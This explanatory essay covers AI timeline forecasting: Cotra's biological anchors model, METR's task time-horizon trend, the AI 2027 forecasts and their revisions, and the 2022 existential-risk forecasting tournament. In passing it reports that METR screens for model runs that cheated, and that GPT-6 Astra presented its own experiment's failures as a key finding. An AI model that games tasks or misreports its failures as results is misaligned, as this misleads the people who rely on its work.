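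This question is narrower than when transformative AI will arrive. Cotra pictured many copies of a single trained model running at once, but several smaller systems might have the same effect. *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives one reason for using the narrower question anyway. Training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force approach, so the date it becomes affordable is a rough upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive, and a cleverer approach could get there sooner.

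### From brains to a quantity of computation

Cotra took the human brain as proof that a finite amount of computation can produce a general intelligence, and asked how much had gone into producing it. Because there are several ways to answer that, she used six comparisons, the "biological anchors". She measured computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. For scale, the most computation-heavy training run of 2019 used about 10²³ FLOP to train AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft.

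Three of the anchors assume a neural network of roughly brain-like size. The formula for training it is:

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the number of operations the model performs in a "subjective second", the time it takes to process what a person processes in one second. Cotra put the brain at about 10¹⁵ operations per second and multiplied by ten, since she expected human designs to be less efficient than natural ones. N is the number of training examples, which grows with the model's number of parameters. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. This is about a second for a model that predicts the next word, but might be months or years per example for one learning to master new professions.

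If H is about nine hours (3 × 10⁴ seconds) and N is roughly 10¹⁴, the calculation is:

10¹⁶ × (3 × 10⁴) × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP

This is 300 billion times what AlphaStar used.

Cotra called the effective horizon, H, her biggest source of uncertainty, and considered any value from one second to several years plausible. In one of her illustrations, developers use a fixed share of the training data for the quickest skills, the same share of what remains for the next quickest, and so on. Lowering that share from 80% to 20% lengthens the effective horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years and raises the computation by a factor of more than 100,000. She knew of no experiment that would settle which share is right, so she split the range into short, medium and long horizons and treated each as a separate anchor.

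The lifetime anchor assumes that machines learn about as efficiently as children. A brain running at 10¹⁵ operations per second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, performs 10²⁴ operations. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily", partly because existing models needed far more experience than a person gets. The language model GPT-3, for example, had trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading.

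For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the brain's computing speed but gave the model a horizon of years and only about 750 million parameters, one for each byte in the human genome. The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumed that the average ancestor's nervous system performed 10⁴ operations per second, about as many as a nematode worm's, and that 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that gives 10⁴¹ operations.

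She then cut off the low end of the distribution, reasoning that if an amount of computation close to AlphaStar's were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model and made a fortune. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10²⁸.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| **Lifetime** | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| **Brain-sized network, short horizon** | 10³¹ | 20% |
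| **Genome** | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| **Brain-sized network, medium horizon** | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| **Brain-sized network, long horizon** | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| **Evolution** | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| **More than any of these** | not estimated | 10% |

The last row is a version of the "something else" column that the flaw-finding company could not fill in. Cotra filled it in by assuming that if the anchors were wrong, transformative AI would not arrive this century. She called this assumption somewhat conservative. Because of it, the 10% probability she set aside for being wrong about the anchors can only make the forecast later. The table has no row for a surprise in the other direction, such as an unforeseen method that needs much less computing power.

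### From computation to a date

The second half of the model estimates how quickly the required computation becomes affordable. This depends on the price of hardware, the efficiency of algorithms (how much computation they need for a given result) and how much anyone is willing to spend. Some inputs to the overall forecast have much more evidence behind them than others.

| Input | Cotra's value | Basis |
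|---|---|---|
| **Genome size** | 750 million bytes | Measured |
| **Brain computation** | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | Judged, using measurements of synapses |
| **Parameters in a brain-sized network** | 3 × 10¹⁴ | Extrapolated from existing networks |
| **Training examples** | Grow a little more slowly than parameters | Extrapolated from much smaller models |
| **Horizon length** | One second to 32 years | Judged |
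| **Weights on the anchors** | 5% to 30% | Judged |
| **Hardware price** | Halves every 2.5 years | Extrapolated |
| **Algorithmic efficiency** | Doubles every 2 to 3 years | Extrapolated, then judged slower |
| **Spending on the largest run** | $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every 2 years up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP | Judged, with past megaprojects as a guide |

Suppose hardware and algorithms each become twice as efficient every 2.5 years. Each then multiplies a project's effective computation by 1.32 a year, and rising spending multiplies it by 1.41. Together they multiply it by about 2.5 a year. On Cotra's assumptions, $1 billion would buy about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. The medium-horizon anchor requires 75 million times more, which at that rate would take 20 years, until 2045.

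Now suppose the true requirement is 1,000 times higher. The delay is:

log(1,000) ÷ log(2.46) = 7.7 years

The date therefore moves to 2053, or to 2037 if the requirement is 1,000 times lower. Exponential growth makes up for a 1,000-fold error in under eight years. It would take closer to twelve years once spending hit its ceiling, because spending could then grow only as fast as the economy.

An error in the growth rate distorts the forecast more, because it lengthens or shortens the whole wait. If effective computation grew tenfold a year, the same gap would close in about eight years instead of 20.

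Cotra combined the full distributions to get a probability for each year. Epoch AI reports these as about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. These are the chances that training would be affordable. As forecasts of transformative AI, she thought they were too high for the near future, because regulation and other obstacles would slow development, and too low for the distant future, because by then researchers would probably have found other routes.

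### Cotra's revisions

Cotra's personal forecast in 2020 was close to the model's, with a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she raised the chance by 2036 to 35% and moved the median to about 2040.

Her most important reason was that she now thought AI would only have to automate most of AI research, rather than do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research, as she had previously imagined. She expected the resulting systems to quickly produce better ones. If human researchers needed ten years to build an AI scientist, a tenfold speed-up would reduce that to one.

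Writing code for AI research also seemed learnable from short examples, so she put more weight on short horizons. She had previously expected long horizons mainly because she thought a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do. She hadn't seen models learn to do this with little training compute, but she had decided that the first transformative models probably wouldn't need to.

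Other changes were more routine. She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, equivalent to about two and a half years of growth at the rate above. She also now expected profitable AI products to attract more research money, which would speed progress in hardware and algorithms.

Cotra acknowledged that she had a reason to revise her forecast too little, because a large revision would make her earlier work look less reasonable. She also acknowledged pressure to revise it too much, because most of her friends expected transformative AI soon and she heard very little criticism from people who thought her dates were too early. She has since shortened her forecast again, to a median of 2031 or 2032 for a less demanding milestone. Under the 2020 model, there was about a 10% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by then.

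### Are brains the right comparison?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was mistaken, an argument central to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten. In his view, AI will not use computation in the way brains do, so the amount a brain uses is a poor guide to how much AI needs. He also expected new methods that no steady trend in efficiency would capture, just as people had learned to build aeroplanes by 1920, when more money would not have bought one in 1900.

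Cotra had partly answered this in advance. She treated the brain's computation as a reasonable guide to the scale of the problem, without claiming that engineers would copy the brain. Machines had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with vastly less computation than evolution used, which suggests that evolution's total is more than enough. Her framework also implied that the best models of 2020 should be less capable than mice and somewhat more capable than bees, and she thought this was not obviously wrong. This is a weak test, because it is hard to compare an animal's abilities with those of a model that writes code.

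Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found Open Philanthropy, defended the report more modestly in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the report useful for ruling out extreme views. This defence works better against people who thought transformative AI was centuries away than against those who expected it within ten years, because the report's low end rested on a judgement about what companies would already have done.

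The other main objection is that Cotra's weights, which are only opinions, determine the answer. She agreed that the weights were debatable and depended on intuitions that differ from person to person. She published more aggressive and more conservative versions of her forecast, and a spreadsheet in which readers could enter their own weights. She thought a reasonable person could, for example, put the chance that all the anchors were too low at 25% instead of her 10%, but she did not see how anyone could defend 50%.

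The date from the growth calculation depends heavily on the weights. Putting all the weight on the short horizon gives 2036, while the medium horizon gives 2045 and the long horizon 2054. The median is fairly stable because the medium-horizon anchor is near the middle of the list and has the largest weight. The chance of an early arrival is much less stable because it comes mostly from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. Someone deciding in 2020 how urgently to fund safety research would care most about that chance.

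David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020 and objected to what he called its "ecumenical" approach to combining the anchors. Cotra treated them as rival hypotheses, one of which is roughly right, so the combined distribution is about as wide as all of them together. If they were instead independent noisy measurements of the same quantity, a Bayesian would average them, giving more weight to the precise ones, as *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* explains for normal distributions. The resulting distribution would be much narrower. Cotra's treatment seems better here, because a child's learning and the whole of animal evolution are not two measurements of the same thing. But readers who change the weights in her spreadsheet would not learn from doing so that she had made this choice.

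Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, proposed forecasting without the biological comparisons. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* asks readers to imagine having 2020's algorithms and a trillion times more computation, list what they could build, and estimate the probability that something on the list would be transformative. That estimate can directly replace the anchors in Cotra's model. It is still a judgement, but it is about machines, which AI researchers have some knowledge of.

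### What happened to the inputs

By February 2026, people could check the report's growth rates against several years of data. The main source is Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which uses Epoch AI figures that John Crox collected in 2025 for a review of a related model. These figures show effective computation growing by a factor of about 10.7 a year. The retrospective gives the expected factor as 3.6, but Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply out to only 2.5, so the report may have underestimated growth by even more.

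Cotra forecast spending well, and the retrospective counts her expectation of huge data centres as an impressive success. People with strong forecasting records did worse. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, they expected the largest training run in the middle of the decade to cost about $35 million, while she assumed $1 billion.

Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency would grow by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's figure is 200%, or a tripling each year. That difference accounts for more than half of the shortfall in effective computation.

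Cotra based her number mainly on one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, about programs that classify images. They retrained six models from 2012 to 2019 and found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system called AlexNet had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate because she reasoned that researchers had been competing directly on image classification, whereas nobody could practise on transformative AI. Her reasoning was sensible. The adjustment moved her number in the wrong direction, but it caused less than a third of the error. A 16-month halving means that efficiency grows by only 68% a year, so her number would have been far too low even if she had used the paper's result unchanged.

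Astral Codex Ten attributes the rest to the choice of task. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy and researchers had already made most of the obvious improvements, so progress was slower than on harder tasks.

Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Most of her effort went into estimating the computation requirement. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that the distribution for this requirement spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. Yet an error of three orders of magnitude in the requirement moves the forecast by less than eight years, which is less than the error in the growth rates moved it.

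The retrospective is less convincing about the horizons. It rules out the short-horizon anchor on the grounds that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, yet are not transformative. But Cotra's horizon is the length of experience needed to train a system, not the length of the tasks it can finish once trained. A model that learned from short examples and then managed long tasks would support the short-horizon anchor.

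The forecast's date, unlike its inputs, cannot yet be checked against the record. The retrospective calls Cotra's median about twenty years too late by comparing it with what forecasters believed in early 2026. Those forecasters had much better evidence than she did, but Keynes's warning about relying on current opinion applies to them too.

### Wrong numbers and wrong structure

A forecast has a parameter error if its variables are right and correctly connected, but one of its numbers is wrong. Correcting that number fixes the forecast. A forecast has a structural error if it omits a variable, or if the variables affect one another in a way the model does not allow. Changing the values of the existing inputs can then fix the forecast only by luck.

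Cotra's estimate of how much computing power a dollar bought in 2020 was a parameter error. Her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress looks like one too. Astral Codex Ten treats it as one and argues that correcting it alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into the related model, it gave a date of 2030.

That model, however, has a different structure. Tom Davidson published it in 2023 as an extension of Cotra's, adding a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. This addition moved the median from 2053 to 2043 before anyone corrected the growth rates. Crox's 2030 therefore reflects an improved structure as well as better numbers. Cotra's 2022 revision was also mostly structural. As a commenter at Astral Codex Ten pointed out, none of her updates simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress.

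Research on training language models provided a clearer example of a structural problem. In 2022, a DeepMind team used a model called Chinchilla to show that developers could get better results from the same computation by training smaller models on more data. Although this helped AI developers, Cotra counted it as a reason to expect transformative AI later. Her method sets the model's size by comparison with the brain and then calculates how much data a model of that size needs, so a finding that models need more data raises the estimate of the computation required. A reader objected that a better training method could hardly delay developers, since they could always keep using the old one. The objection seems right unless the brain's size really does determine how large the model has to be.

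Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, identified another structural weakness. Cotra gave the computation requirement a very wide range but entered the price and efficiency trends as single values. The model therefore understated the uncertainty in the inputs she had studied least. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that forecasters in early 2026 considered most likely. A range for efficiency from her 30% up to 200% would have put far more probability on the 2030s, even with the same best guess.

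The two kinds of error are not always easy to tell apart, as estimates of algorithmic progress show. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of growth, all roughly three to four times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets a far higher figure by measuring how quickly the computation needed to match a level of ability falls after a model first reaches it. If the rate depends this much on which tasks and models people compare, there may be no single correct value that Cotra could have entered.

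Later models have changed the part of Cotra's model that critics attacked most. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* replaces the biological anchors with scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's computation and its performance. The AI Futures Model, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revises, originally based the requirement on the length of coding tasks that AI systems can finish. Both still compare a requirement with growing effective computation, so they also depend on the rate of algorithmic progress.

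## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can finish: METR's trend and the AI 2027 forecast

Cotra's 2020 forecast started from what goes into an AI model. Forecasters can also extend the trend in what AI systems can do, and many of them use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that trend continued and carried over to real work, within five years AI systems would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month.

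### How METR measures a horizon

METR first times people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs an AI model six times on each task, checks for runs in which the model cheated, and fits a curve relating success to task length:

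chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If b is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has a 67% chance of finishing a one-hour task and a 33% chance of finishing a four-hour one. Its 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90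 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a re-analysis of METR's 228 tasks, found that this holds well overall, but that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI models. A model could therefore go from a 2-minute to a 30-minute horizon, which is nearly four doublings, without becoming much more capable.

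### The trend and its error ranges

According to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the horizon grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or one every 3.1 months. But GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, already had a horizon of about 4 minutes. Counting from then, the same growth took 35 months, or 4.7 months per doubling. *AGI Progress Journal* reports that METR's own estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is 122.6 days, or about four months, with a range from 99.6 to 149.1 days.

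The 12-hour estimate is for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes this wide range to a shortage of long tasks, many of which have guessed completion times because nobody has timed a person on them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. In January, METR had increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. But METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which announced the new set, warned that the set still had relatively few tasks that the latest models failed.

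If a model succeeds at almost every task in the set, the task length at which its chance of success falls to 50% lies beyond most of the data, so the estimate depends largely on the assumptions behind the curve. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

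METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026, using much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. A horizon of 12 hours in February that doubles every four months reaches 40 hours in September, so the new figure roughly fits that trend.

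Forecasts of slower growth were less accurate. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. She had started from the slower trend since 2019 and added a little in case the recent speed-up was real. *METR Time Horizons*, written soon afterwards, put recent growth at tenfold a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months, the pace METR found in November. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) took up a sizeable share of spending on computation.

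The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, an error of that size moves a forecast date by about five months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are shorter than a typical professional would need, and the true horizon has grown faster than METR's chart shows.

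### Two curves that start together

A working month is about 167 hours. Starting from 12 hours, the number of doublings needed to reach it is:

log₂(167 ÷ 12) = 3.8

At four months per doubling, that takes 15 months, until May 2027. But Opus 4.6's true horizon is uncertain. If the horizon was 66 hours, the wait is only 5 months, and if it was 5.3 hours, the wait is 20 months. Varying the doubling time across METR's range gives a wait of 12 to 19 months.

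Now suppose that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for n doublings is:

4 + 4(0.9) + 4(0.9)² + … = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

For 3.8 doublings the total is 13 months, only two months less than before. But 0.9ⁿ never falls below zero, so the total never exceeds 40 months, however many doublings it includes, and on this formula the horizon becomes infinite in June 2029.

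| Months after February 2026 | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| **6** | 34 hours | 35 hours |
| **12** | 96 hours | 125 hours |
| **24** | 4.6 working months | 2.5 working years |
| **36** | 3 working years | 23,000 working years |
| **40** | 6 working years | Infinite |

After six months the two curves differ by one hour, but the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 alone is about 60 hours wide, so such measurements can't tell the curves apart. *AGI Progress Journal* fitted several curves to thirteen record-setting models. An exponential explained 97.8% of the variation, while an accelerating curve and an S-curve that levels off each explained 97.5%.

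METR prefers the exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, another curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR rejects the S-curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, but it warns that tiny differences in early data can imply very different ceilings for such a curve. So the lack of a slowdown so far is weak evidence about whether one will come.

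A company planning for AI that can do month-long projects can mostly ignore the choice of curve and focus on the doubling time, but that choice can determine the forecast for projects that take several years.

There is a reasonable argument for an infinite horizon. A person who can run a six-month project probably needs few new skills to run a twelve-month one, so later doublings may be easier than earlier ones. An AI system that could do anything people can do, however long it took them, would have an infinite horizon. AI could also speed up its own development. These arguments don't establish whether each doubling should take 10% less time than the one before, 2% less or the same time. The infinite horizon would be a little over three years away at 10% and nearly 17 years away at 2%.

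### AI 2027 and titotal's critique

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI progressing from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. A separate timelines model supported these dates by forecasting the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that could do the work of an AI company's best engineers faster and more cheaply.

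In one version of the model, the forecasters extended METR's trend until the horizon reached a length they judged sufficient, then shortened the wait to account for AI speeding up AI research. In another version, they forecast when AI would master a set of research-engineering tests and added guesses for how long it would take to close the remaining gaps between those tests and real work. The forecasters gave a lot of weight to an accelerating horizon trend, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the last.

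In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2025) objected that this curve had little support and strongly influenced the forecast dates. One of titotal's main complaints was that the results hardly depended on how capable AI was at the start. This happens because the 40-month limit in the formula above does not depend on the starting horizon. Suppose the best model in February 2026 had managed only 12 seconds instead of 12 hours, a horizon 3,600 times shorter. With a constant four-month doubling, month-long tasks would be 62 months away instead of 15, a delay of 47 months. On the accelerating curve, they would be 32 months away instead of 13, a delay of only 19 months.

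*The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, describes setting the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero in the model's code because the curve looked suspicious, without noticing how strange it was. The response nevertheless makes a case for using flawed models. Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 reward for finding mistakes and agreed to fix most of them. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and that theirs was the "least bad" model of AI timelines anyone had. Lifland later said that the corrections might move their median significantly. He had released an updated model shortly before the critique appeared, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied to it.

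titotal wanted a model to have a strong conceptual justification or a record of matching data before anyone made decisions with it. Another participant in the discussion asked whether any existing model met that standard. It's a fair question, since people have to make decisions about AI anyway, but being the best available model doesn't make a model informative. When the answer depends on a curve that the data cannot confirm, forecasters can at least publish the dates with and without it, so that readers can see how much of the forecast they are taking on trust.

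### The authors' revised dates

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. By then they had replaced the timelines model with the AI Futures Model, and their forecasts kept changing.

| Date | Main change | Forecast |
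|---|---|---|
| **Around the start of 2026** | New model, with a 5.5-month doubling time | Automated coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| **April 2026** | Doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months and a lower requirement | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| **August 2026** | Coding speed-ups and revenue as new evidence | 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| **November 2026** | Evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 (all the authors) |

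In this model, an automated coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The standard for a superhuman AI researcher is higher, because the company would have to prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human team working without AI.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the April revision. Newly measured models had continued the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Assuming plain exponential growth from a 12-hour horizon gives a rough estimate of the effect of these changes. Reaching three working years takes 9.0 doublings, or 49 months at the old pace. Reaching one working year takes 7.4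 doublings, or 30 months at the new pace. Between a third and a half of that difference comes from the lower requirement, which is a judgement that measuring the horizon could not correct.

In August the authors acknowledged this weakness in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which says that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people disagree strongly about how much the trend should accelerate. Their new preferred method used coding "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. They subtracted one from this factor, estimated how long the result took to double, and extended that trend until it reached the level they expected of an automated coder. This method uses evidence from real work, but they still had to choose a curve and an endpoint.

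The November revision was the largest. Earlier that month, METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They looked for the reason but reached no firm conclusion.

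They then forecast the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways. Extending recent progress in "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try, gave July or September 2027. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027, and extending staff members' own reports of uplift gave mid-2028. When they kept only the simulated histories from the AI Futures Model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027. In many of those histories, AI sped up very steeply, and the median moved later when the histories also had to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

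The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because all the methods extend the same recent burst of progress and several use evidence from a single company. If that burst turns out to be temporary, all the dates will be too early.

### From measured tasks to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a computer can grade the results, while most jobs involve other people and goals that nobody has written down. The contractors METR timed also knew little about the projects, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer rather than by someone who knows the project well. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and that it scores substantially lower when graders judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises how people share the chart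 as evidence that AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have made fast progress in coding and mathematics partly because a computer can check the answers and reward a model for correct ones. This is much harder for tasks like choosing a research direction.

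Epoch AI tested models on its own work, including graphic design, data analysis and research planning, and graded them by the standards it applies to its employees. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if a person had submitted it.

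The mistakes were the kind an automatic test can easily miss. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it gave them so little room to write that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into a graphic that was supposed to match Epoch's style, although it had plenty of examples.

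*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models in November, and none met the employee standard on any task either. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

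These scores can understate progress. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers keep removing the tasks that models master, the average score on the remaining tasks can stay below 100% even as AI takes over more of the work.

### Can AI speed up research without automating it?

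AI can fail Epoch's standard on every task and still save researchers a lot of time. If AI did 80% of a project's work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would go five times faster, even though AI could not have finished it alone. The 20% left to people would keep it from going any faster.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that changed the AI 2027 authors' minds, directly examined the pace of research inside a company, which avoids the difficult step of extrapolating from test tasks to real work. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders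 can't verify the estimated twofold speed-up, though they can check the arithmetic that leads from it to a date in 2027.

Lifland and colleagues note that making overall progress 1.7 times faster is a much bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times more productive. Progress also depends on computing power for experiments, which faster employees do not supply. This dependence makes METR's estimate more striking if it is right, and a shortage of computing power could eventually hold research back.

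Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop behind such extrapolations into three steps: better AI does more research work, that work increases the total research effort, and the greater effort produces better AI. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI does far more research work as it improves, and therefore that it will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected.

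Davidson changed his mind much less about the step from research work to total effort, which also depends on computing power. The twofold speed-up counts against economists who expected shortages of computing power to prevent any such gain, but he had always thought shortages were more likely to appear later. Some new methods may also work only at larger scales of training, so no number of AI researchers could discover them without more hardware.

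## Putting a probability on AI catastrophe: the 2022 forecasting tournament and its critics

Forecasters can extend past trends to predict computing power or the length of tasks that AI can finish, but they have no such trend for the chance that AI will kill a large part of humanity, because nothing like that has happened. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, asked participants to estimate that chance and offered them money for persuading one another.

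### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of its 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. The other 89 were experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear war, climate change or existential risk in general.

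Participants answered 59 questions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they first forecast alone and then debated in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts could debate each other and revise their forecasts again.

Rewarding accuracy was harder. Three months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because forecasters wait too long to find out whether they were right and can learn little about the long run from most short-run events. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say and scored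 better the closer they came. The hope is that the best way to predict other careful people's answers is to work out the right answer yourself.

| Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI experts** | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| **Superforecasters** | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The organisers counted any fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that the upper-quartile estimate among AI experts and the lower-quartile estimate among superforecasters differ by a factor of at least 100. The two groups' medians differ by a factor of eight, but the middle half of the AI experts' estimates alone spans a factor of 48.

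Despite this, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks.

### Why argument changed so little

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Some of the reasons were practical. Participants who commented on the announcement described slow written exchanges with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and said enthusiasm ran out before the two sides met. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts may also have been atypical of their fields, since 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement takes AI risk unusually seriously.

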